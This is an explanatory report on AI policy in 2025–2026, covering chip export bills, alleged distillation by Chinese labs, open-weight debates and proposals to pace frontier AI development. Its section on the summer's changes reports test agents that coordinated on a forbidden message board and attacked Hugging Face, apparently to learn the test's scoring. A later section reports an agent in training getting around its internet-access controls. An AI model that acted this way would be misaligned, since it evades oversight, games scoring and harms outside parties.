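- **The Chip Security Act**, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. If a chip sold to Malaysia turned up in Shenzhen, the seller would have to report it.
- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to two in January 2026.
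- **The MATCH Act**, introduced in spring 2026, concerns chip-making tools. It would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions, which was one of Chhabra's main requests.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of the three bills that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Commerce Department can still tighten the rules without Congress, as it did for rented chips in late 2026, but a later decision can undo such changes just as quickly.

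### What the distillation figures show

Chip controls limit how much a Chinese lab can discover on its own, but not what it can learn from an American model over the internet. OpenAI's terms of use forbid training competing models on its models' outputs, and in January 2025 the company said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had done so. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had evaded its restrictions by using outside services to hide where their requests came from. It described their methods but said much less about the scale of the activity.

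Later that month, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main abilities it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, analysing data |
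| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that spread the requests over thousands of accounts. If Anthropic closed one account, the reseller could replace it with another. Anthropic also said that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

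Only Anthropic can see its logs, so outsiders cannot easily check who was behind the accounts. DeepSeek gave its most detailed answer on distillation in a *Nature* paper on R1 in September 2025. It wrote that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the model might have learned from them indirectly, but that this was not deliberate. This explanation is plausible, since the internet now contains a lot of ChatGPT's writing, but it does not address OpenAI's and Anthropic's later accusations about accounts.

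The figures for the three labs should also be judged separately. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. Anthropic attributes 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of that number. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who trains open models, thought they would have made a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model. The 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax are about 16 times DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, and could have mattered a good deal if MiniMax chose its questions well.

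The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation takes about six and a half months off the American lead, much more than Lambert's remark would suggest. That is roughly the whole difference between the lead the institute predicts from computing power and the actual lead, so anything else that helps Chinese labs catch up, such as published research or more efficient designs, would have almost no effect. The true effect of distillation is therefore probably smaller, though still large enough to matter when the lead is only six or seven months.

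OpenAI's complaint is also in tension with its position on copyright. It told the White House that its models may learn from other people's work because they make something new from it "without eroding the commercial value" of the original. A Chinese model that learns from ChatGPT and sells for a tenth of the price does erode ChatGPT's commercial value, so OpenAI can distinguish that model's training from its own. But many writers and newspapers say ChatGPT erodes the value of their work too, and OpenAI has to show that they are wrong if it wants to rely on this distinction.

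### Open weights as a weapon and as a leak

A developer that releases a model's weights openly can't cut off users by closing their accounts. This drew the attention of American politicians in November 2024, when Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a chatbot on Meta's open Llama model for military uses such as intelligence analysis and planning. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited this as a reason to pass a bill on AI export controls, according to Fortune (2024).

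Meta said that Chinese military researchers had broken its rules by using its AI, and that one outdated version of an American model was "irrelevant" to the competition with China, according to GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*. Four months later, Meta told the White House that controls on open models would take America out of the race and let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. Anthropic asked the same officials for export restrictions on "certain model weights". OpenAI said America needed both open and closed models, and that any controls on weights should not get in the way of American models beating Chinese ones.

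The Trump administration backed open models in its July 2025 Action Plan, despite the worries about Llama and about American start-ups using DeepSeek. Semafor described the new approach as "the more the merrier", as long as AI advanced on American terms.

The argument returned a year later, after Moonshot showed Kimi K3. On 24 July 2026, Huang published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also signed. He argued that open models give American developers more to build with and help the people who defend computer networks.

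When Amodei answered three days later, he did not support a blanket ban on open weights, Axios reported. He demanded mandatory safety tests, which could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model but cannot stop Moonshot, because it publishes from Beijing. Presumably for that reason, he also called for tighter controls on chips and distillation, which would make it harder for Moonshot to build such a model.

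Zuckerberg's essay in favour of wide access came out the next day. In August, as Meta returned to releasing open models, he added that government policy should remove barriers that put American developers at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, including in training data, according to Nolan (2026). OpenAI had made much the same argument about copyright in March 2025. Nolan thought openness would also give Meta a political argument for government support.

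Huang, Zuckerberg and Amodei were all reacting to the fact that good Chinese models are free to download. America should publish competitive models of its own if the main danger is that the world will build on Chinese technology, because a bank in Nairobi that wants to run AI on its own computers will otherwise choose Kimi or Qwen. But if the main danger is that criminals and hostile armies will get powerful models, another free model makes things worse, whichever country it comes from.

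How far the two aims conflict depends on which model a company publishes. Suppose the best American model is six months ahead of the best Chinese one. If its developer publishes the weights, Chinese labs can download them the same day, and that part of the lead is gone. They can also train their own models on its answers without using fake accounts. But if the developer publishes a model that is only as good as Kimi K3, it gives China little it doesn't already have, and the bank in Nairobi gets an American alternative.

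So Meta's argument about China is strong for models that only match the Chinese ones but weak for models at the frontier. Google and OpenAI already make roughly this distinction, selling access to their best models and giving away weaker ones. This probably made the July letter easy for them to sign, so their signatures are poor evidence that they would publish a frontier model to beat China.

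## Slowing down without losing the lead

Controls on chips and distillation are meant to slow China down. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that American companies slow down too, though only as much as they could without falling behind China. Several of his rivals said they agreed, but they did not all mean the same thing.

### Four ways of holding back

In this debate, "pause" and "slowdown" can refer to any of four policies.

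| Policy | What a company does | Do its capabilities keep growing? | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stops training more capable models | No | A bill in Congress to ban superintelligence |
| Conditional pause | Stops some work until it has fixed a problem | Partly | OpenAI's two-week training pause in August |
| Delayed release | Finishes a model but keeps it from customers | Yes | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra |
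| Pacing | Keeps building models, but more slowly | Yes, more slowly | Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps with research |

A delayed release keeps criminals from using a new model, but the developer's own staff can still use it, including to build the next one. Delaying release also does nothing to prevent accidents during testing, such as the one that did most to start this debate.

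### What changed in the summer

Amodei thought the six-month pause that campaigners called for in 2023 made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not deceive or hack to a significant degree. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough to learn from.

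He also explained what the time would be used for better than he had in 2025, when he suggested spending six months on safety without describing the work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he gave: running the labs more carefully, aligning models with human values, testing for longer, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

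Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the pace. One was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors. Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That figure shows that the work has changed, but it's a poor measure of how much faster the work goes, since people may still choose the experiments and wait for the results.

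The other was the break-in at Hugging Face. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a hacking test attacked the company, which was not one of the test's targets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

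Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. Amodei worried more about the agents' behavior, because some had sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group with similar aims could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can work together against their developer's intentions. The forecast is much less certain, because Amodei gave no calculation for it, and defenders will also have better AI in a year. But he was right to treat the attack as more than OpenAI's problem, since Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests.

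### From a standards body to three steps

Hassabis made his proposal on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so he can't have been responding to the news. He wanted the industry to pay for a standards body overseen by the federal government, roughly like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Such a body could decide which tests a model must pass, but it would slow the companies down only if the tests were hard enough to hold models back.

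The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in late July. More than 1,300 people, including staff from every American frontier lab, had signed it by the time Fist and Khan discussed it in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Because they were asking for the means to slow down later, someone who opposed slowing down in 2026 could sign the letter.

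OpenAI and Anthropic used their official accounts to support the letter. Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress thought the letter rested on three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. They were uncertain, but recommended preparing now in ways that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

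The companies could also have tried to agree on a pace among themselves. In early September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for all frontier labs to negotiate a joint pacing agreement immediately and let outsiders verify it. The call presented the agreement as an addition to laws, which would probably come too slowly.

Amodei's three steps of 12 September combined these ideas: embedded evaluators first, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators come first because a company has no reason to believe a rival's promise to slow down unless somebody can check it.

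### The second essay and the waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes what its five principles would require:

1. Companies would assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
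3. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies.
4. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Amodei opposed broad preemption because he wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also wanted people to be able to sue a company that had obeyed the law but been careless. Writing on thezvi, Mowshowitz agreed with both positions but saw little in the first two principles to stop a company from writing a worthless risk report or running tests that change nothing.

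The waiting period is the most original part. Amodei compared it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a company needs six months to build a new model with the current one's help, and the new model then makes research twice as fast. If the company uses the new model immediately, the next one takes three months. If it waits 90 days, it does half the work with the older model in that time and the rest with the new model in six weeks, for a total of four and a half months.

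A waiting period also limits how often the cycle can repeat. If a model has to be 90 days old before it helps build its successor, developers could build only about four such generations a year. That limit would matter most if AI became able to build a successor in days.

Anthropic already imposes a much shorter wait on itself. According to Freedom Bunker, a newly trained model that advances the frontier may not work on future models for 14 days, except on safety. In the example above, this would add only about a week to the three months. The wait would still allow 26 generations a year, though it does give staff two weeks to study a model before relying on it.

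The company also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, that Anthropic was using the time to improve security and alignment, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

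He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair in calendar time, but pretraining is now only a small part of the labs' work. Qian cites an estimate that its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power would fall from 67 per cent in early 2024 to 7 per cent by late 2026. Anthropic could therefore keep improving its existing models with most of its chips while the new one waited. The delay may still slow Anthropic more than the 7 per cent figure suggests, because later training builds on the pretrained model.

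Outsiders also can't tell when Anthropic would have started pretraining otherwise, since companies rarely publish their training schedules. An embedded evaluator could confirm it.

### What the other companies said and did

Altman answered the September essay within days. He agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, said this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised to admit embedded evaluators too.

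OpenAI had already stopped some of its work by then. For two weeks in August, it paused training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed the controls on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests.

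These were conditional pauses and a delayed release. OpenAI stopped because it had lost control of something, and it resumed, or planned to resume, once it had better safeguards. Anthropic did the same in the summer, when it suspended outside hacking tests and some riskier training for several weeks. Such pauses show that a company will accept some delay after an accident. They are weaker evidence that it would slow down while everything seemed to be going well, as pacing requires.

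Musk endorsed Amodei's proposal but removed much of its substance. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If every company followed his version, releases would be delayed, but the agents inside their test systems would become more capable just as fast as before.

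Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support. But between mid-October and 18 November, Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development that Amodei gave as his first reason to slow down. Google may have built and tested all four models properly, but releasing them so close together is hard to describe as slowing down.

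Zuckerberg disagreed more openly. In mid-September, he suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His position is at least consistent, because companies don't need an agreed limit on pace if each holds back its own models when they seem unsafe. But this approach depends on every company judging its own models honestly while its rivals are releasing theirs.

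All these companies later signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei said recommended steps similar to his first. By the end of November, only Anthropic had both proposed a specific waiting period and adopted a version of it.

### Slowing by no more than the lead

Amodei told CBS News that China's refusal to slow down was his "toughest dilemma", according to *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* in The Straits Times.

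His condition that democracies slow down by no more than their lead is hard to reconcile with the extra time he wants. In the September essay, he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. In November, he put the American lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months. If China keeps its speed, a two-year slowdown would exceed that lead, and a one-year slowdown would use up all of it even at the top of his range. So either China has to slow down as well, or the lead has to grow a great deal first.

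ChinaTalk argued that China might slow down somewhat without agreeing to, because its labs learn from American models. But American labs have been making their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says that testers who try to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent.

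If these defences last, the American lead should grow. But Chinese labs would depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China. Even Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences. Coding models are especially hard to protect, since a customer has to see the code and can train another model on it.

America's advantage in computing power gives it more room to slow down than its lead in months suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts that advantage at nine to one over China. He argues that it will matter more as AI takes over research, because a country with more chips can run more automated researchers and more experiments.

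The Institute for Progress equates its higher estimate of 16 to one, or four doublings, with a lead of about 13 months. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, American labs could stop using half their chips for new models and lose only about three months of the lead their computing power should bring. The actual loss could easily be larger or smaller, because the estimate relies on how past models improved with computing power.

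The ratio also compares national totals, but American labs don't share their chips. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while America could not. If five American labs divided a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have less than twice as much computing power as a single Chinese project that used all of China's. Chinese labs now compete with one another too, so such a project would be a large change, but the condition ought to allow for that sort of change.

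Most safety rules would reduce America's lead far less than pacing would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. This is a good answer to people who cite competition with China as a reason to oppose audits and published test results. It doesn't settle whether America could keep its lead with a 90-day wait for every new model.

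The usual ways of enlarging the lead can make it harder to slow down safely. Many people in Washington want tighter controls on China before America slows down, but Qian notes that they also want to push American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement. A country that automates AI research to gain time to slow down has already taken the risk that slowing down was meant to avoid.

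### What an agreement with China would have to check

If China slows down by the same amount, the lead no longer limits how much American companies can slow down. The last step Amodei proposed was to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, but he warned that compliance would be difficult to verify. He mentioned the Cold War Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as a precedent. In those talks, the United States and the Soviet Union limited weapons that they could largely count from satellites, such as missiles in silos, so neither had to let the other's inspectors in.

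AI is harder to count, because the same chips can do harmless work in the morning and forbidden work in the afternoon.

| What an agreement might limit | How the other side could check | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| The largest data centres | Satellite images and electricity use | Mostly |
| The number of advanced chips | Sales records, and chips that report their location | Partly, since smuggled and rented chips are hard to trace |
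| Training of more capable models | Inspectors, or chips that keep records nobody can alter | Not reliably |
| Use of a new model to build the next | Access to a lab's internal systems | Only where a lab admits evaluators |

A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is difficult to hide, but a satellite can't show whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. Its electricity use doesn't show this either, because in much of today's training a model produces huge numbers of attempted answers, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

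Amodei's waiting period would be among the hardest limits to verify, because someone would have to see which model a lab's researchers were using each day. Beijing would have to let outsiders into DeepSeek or Alibaba, and American labs would have to admit someone Beijing trusted. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far been reluctant to give full access even to evaluators they chose themselves.

The employees who signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked governments to help develop these tools, so they evidently thought the tools did not exist yet. Their view is good evidence, because many of them would have known about such tools.

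The blog Continuations proposes a "coarse but verifiable" agreement. It argues that both countries would gain from a slowdown because China could build up demand at home and depend less on exports, and America could repair its energy policy. Other countries could build more gigawatt-sized data centres, so the main limits would presumably fall on American and Chinese ones. Satellites could check limits on big data centres. But a government could spread its training over many smaller sites, and better methods would let both sides get more from the same chips, so the limits would have to tighten over time.

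China also needs a reason to sign an agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, and to give up throttling in exchange for pacing. If he is right about China, Amodei's second and third steps conflict. Amodei wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. If both countries then slow down equally, the lead stays the same, which Salib thinks China would refuse.

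Amodei could answer that a country in a weak position accepts terms it dislikes, and that China could at least avoid falling further behind. Salib's threat has a similar logic, but it might also convince Beijing that the agreement was part of an American plan to hold China back.

The tone of Amodei's essays doesn't help negotiation. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci objected that Amodei could hardly expect China to negotiate after he had described it as a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". Falcucci suggested starting from what both countries stand to lose. In the milder November essay, Amodei still insisted on export controls but praised the new hotline on which the two governments can report AI incidents to each other, though the hotline doesn't limit what anyone builds.

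AI Impacts asked on its blog why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei can't agree among themselves to pause and then phone China's leader, given that all four have warned of enormous risks and blame the race for making them continue. The question is a little unfair, because the four men answer to investors or a parent company, and an agreement between competitors might be illegal. Still, they have reported little effort to reach one, and none has described making an offer that a rival turned down.

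### A cartel, a gift to China, or far too little

Critics of pacing attack it from opposite directions, and some of their objections contradict each other.

The first objection is that pacing would be a cartel. American competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to hold back production, and slowing down together could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's help. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that unrestrained competition was likely to produce the worst results, but doubted that the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed to slow everyone down, and was about to sell shares.

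A slowdown would suit the leader if it kept every company in its current position. But the waiting period falls mainly on companies with powerful new models, so a smaller company that is catching up may lose less time to it than Anthropic does. Amodei's second essay asks for a law and says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A law would guard against a cartel better than a private agreement would.

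Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expected companies with large legal teams to write the rules in their own favour. His worry about officials deserves an answer, particularly since the Pentagon had punished Anthropic that year for refusing a contract term. A government that can block unsafe models could also block a model because it dislikes the developer. Independent courts and published reasons for each decision would reduce that danger, though a lawsuit can take longer than a model stays useful.

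*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) raises the second objection and sides with President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. A long American halt could well help China if China continued, but Amodei proposes a much smaller slowdown, along with tighter chip controls that no Chinese company would want. Chinese state media did not welcome the plan, and the Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". That doesn't prove the slowdown is harmless to America, since the newspaper may have objected only to the export controls. The larger risk for America is that it slows down and then fails to enforce the controls, which would leave it with the drawbacks of Amodei's plan and little of the protection.

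Bauschard thinks the fear behind this objection undermines itself. If AI becomes so powerful that factories, minerals and alliances no longer matter, he asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control it. People who expect AI to become that powerful therefore have the most reason to want it built slowly.

People who think pacing is far too little take that expectation seriously. Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's second essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", which he and Senator Bernie Sanders have put into a bill. Their ban would remove the need to guess how many months of safety work are enough. But it would need a test for when a model is too powerful, and it could not bind China by itself, which campaigners for a pause mostly accept. Astral Codex Ten quotes the group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that includes China.

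Amodei's own numbers partly support these critics. In the example of the 90-day wait, each new generation of models took six weeks longer. He hopes for one or two extra years, and at that rate it would take about eight generations to gain one. His safety thresholds could delay a dangerous model much longer, since a company would have to meet them however long it took, but he has not said what they would be. If they are strict, American companies might have to stop for longer than their lead over China, and he would have to choose between the two dangers he has warned about.

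## How politicians and the press use the companies' statements

Amodei's September essay warned both of AI that people cannot control and of China getting ahead. Few of the politicians and journalists who responded took up both warnings. Within a week, Americans had criticized the essay as help for China and Chinese officials had criticized it as a plan against China, and both could support their criticism with accurate quotations.

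### The week after 12 September

The essay reached people who were already worried. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The post had 172 million views when Mok (2026) described the week's events in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Three American security agencies had also just accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

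The table shows which part of the essay each official or state newspaper answered. It draws on KPBS and Qi.

| Who | When | Part of the essay | Used to argue that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Times, in an editorial | 13 September | Controls on China | America wants to contain China |
| China's Foreign Ministry | 14 September | Warning about a Chinese lead | Countries should work together on AI |
| President Trump | 14 September | Slowdown | New rules would help China |
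| House Speaker Mike Johnson | 15 September | Slowdown, as if it were a moratorium | Companies can regulate themselves |
| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | By 16 September | Both | Labs should be accountable, and America should stay ahead |

Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. Trump accused Amodei of helping China, but NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* pointed out that both men agree that China must not catch up. Trump has been softer on China than Amodei. He allowed the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which Amodei wanted to stop, and his administration had held back from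 punishing Chinese companies for distillation, partly because Beijing can cut off the rare earths that American missiles and drones need.

Johnson said America could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China. Amodei had not asked for one, and had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Amodei shares the fear that China would jump ahead, as he told ChinaTalk in early 2025, but he wants a bigger lead so that America can pass a safety law and still stay ahead, whereas Johnson wants no such law. European governments also responded that halting AI was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026), though Amodei had not proposed a halt.

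Amodei's American critics divided in the same way. Leavy focused on the slowdown and sided with Trump. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) focused on the passages on China and accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War, noting that Amodei had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". Shultz still thought Amodei was better than his rivals on safety and regulation.

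On 18 September, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times argued in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) that the companies wanted to protect their market position. It quoted David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who had called the proposal "a regulatory capture". Sacks wants America to beat China and has said that every month counts, but the newspaper could still use his criticism because he and its editors both wanted readers to distrust Amodei's motives.

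The pattern has exceptions. Bessent kept both halves, though he dropped the idea of a slower pace. Bauschard also addressed both. He accepted that America can't simply stop while China continues, but called the claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". The Chinese experts Qi interviewed treated both halves as one plan against China. One of them, Zhou Mi, thought Americans assume other countries will treat America as America would treat them.

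Agreeing with only half of an argument is fair, but it becomes misleading when that half depends on the other. Amodei wanted America to slow down only as far as its lead allowed, and without that limit his proposal becomes the moratorium Johnson rejected. He wanted chip controls partly to make a slowdown possible, and if that purpose is left out, they look like nothing more than containment.

### Five reports of the same essay

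Amodei's essay is 3,800 words long, according to NDTV. The introduction, which includes his summary of the three steps, never uses the word "China". It mentions only "authoritarian powers", "authoritarian governments" and, in general terms, "geopolitical dilemmas". A reporter who read only the introduction could write an accurate story about a slowdown without mentioning China.

Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* covers Amodei's case for slowing AI development. Two days later, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), in The Next Web, reported Beijing's response.

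| Report | What the headline stresses | Near the top | Chip controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mint | Slowing down | A warning that AI could kill everyone this decade | No |
| Outlook India | Slowing down, in three steps | Safety measures need time to catch up | No |
| The Indian Express | The plan and its problems | AI that builds its successors | Yes |
| KPBS | A call to curb China's AI | Beijing's anger, then the wider slowdown | Yes |
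| Stan | Beijing's rejection of the slowdown | The slowdown, then the ban on chip sales | Yes |

Mint's report did not mention that Amodei wanted tighter controls on China, and the KPBS headline did not mention that he wanted American companies to slow down. The difference probably has more to do with timing than politics, since Mint and Outlook India covered the essay itself, while KPBS and The Next Web covered the reaction in Beijing. Five reports, three of them Indian, are not enough to show how the press as a whole covered the essay.

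The Indian Express called the attack on Hugging Face an "OpenAI-Hugging Face experiment", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* later called it a "joint project" between the two companies. Both descriptions are wrong, because Hugging Face was the victim. Amodei may have contributed to the confusion by calling the attack "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", which sounds like a partnership. The mistake matters because he gave the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and an experiment that goes wrong between partners is much less alarming than a break-in.

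Some writers also treated the views of the Global Times as those of China's government. The phrase "Cold War playbook" comes from the newspaper's editorial, but Stan's headline attributed the idea to "Beijing", and Alberto attributed the phrase to Xi Jinping. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party and seldom strays far from official views, but an editorial does not bind the government. Less than two weeks later, Xi agreed to talks with Trump about AI, which would be surprising if he had already dismissed the subject as a Cold War plot.

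### What senators asked in 2023 and 2025

For years, American lawmakers have used the parts of the companies' statements that suit them. At the Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat in the chair, read out a line from Altman's 2015 blog that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind, apparently without meaning to turn a warning about extinction into one about employment. Altman answered about jobs. He said that the industry could do the world significant harm only after another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear.

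Senators still took the warnings seriously. In September 2023, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for powerful models, much like the one Altman had supported. China was already part of the discussion. That July, Amodei told the same subcommittee that models might soon help people make biological weapons, and his first recommendation was to secure the chip supply so that America could keep its lead.

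Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six hearings this subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped short passages of their testimony into themes. Industry witnesses kept returning to three ideas, which senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and what Leach calls "AI nationalism".

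AI nationalism here means the belief that American companies are doing necessary work for the country's values and interests. William Dally of Nvidia urged senators to weigh security concerns against preserving the American lead. Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects deepfakes, warned them not to copy China's state-driven rules. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values and asked how America could promote AI that strengthened democracy.

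Leach thinks senators took this idea from the industry, but the order of the hearings doesn't support that very well. Coons spoke at the first hearing, Dally at the third and Gupta at the fifth, so Coons can't have got his concern from their testimony. He could have picked it up from lobbyists or from earlier debates about telecoms equipment, or he could have come to it on his own.

Another limit of the study is that Leach chose representative quotations and did not count how often each idea came up, so it can't show whether China dominated the hearings or was mentioned in passing. Leach also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. He regards most claims about AI's abilities as hype, and writes that Altman and Blumenthal would not consider regulation that slowed AI or limited the companies' power. That is hard to reconcile with the licences both men favoured, which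 could have done either. The paper is useful as a record of which arguments senators and companies shared, but much less useful for establishing who persuaded whom.

By 2025, the proposal to license AI had become an embarrassment. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May, titled *Winning the AI Race*, the Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, asked Altman how much it would harm America's chances in that race to adopt a European-style system requiring government approval of AI in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He also said he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules.

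Altman gave Cruz the answer Cruz needed, and his position had clearly changed. But the hearings also differed in other ways. A privacy and law subcommittee led by a Democrat is likely to ask about harm, while a commerce committee led by a Republican is likely to ask about competition. DeepSeek had also released R1 between the two hearings. A fair comparison would require asking Altman the same question in both years, and Cruz's question differed slightly from Blumenthal's, since advance approval for AI in general is broader than a licence for the few most powerful models.

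### California's two bills

California lawmakers used the companies' safety promises to argue for regulating them. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against mass casualties and other catastrophic harm. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter, arguing that only the federal government should regulate frontier AI because of its importance to national security and American competitiveness. Wiener replied that the bill would have large labs test their models for catastrophic risks, which they had already said they would do.

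The reply was strong because OpenAI and 15 other developers had promised safety frameworks at Seoul three months earlier. But a developer could keep that promise and still sincerely oppose the bill, because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy that turns out badly, whereas it can be sued for breaking a law.

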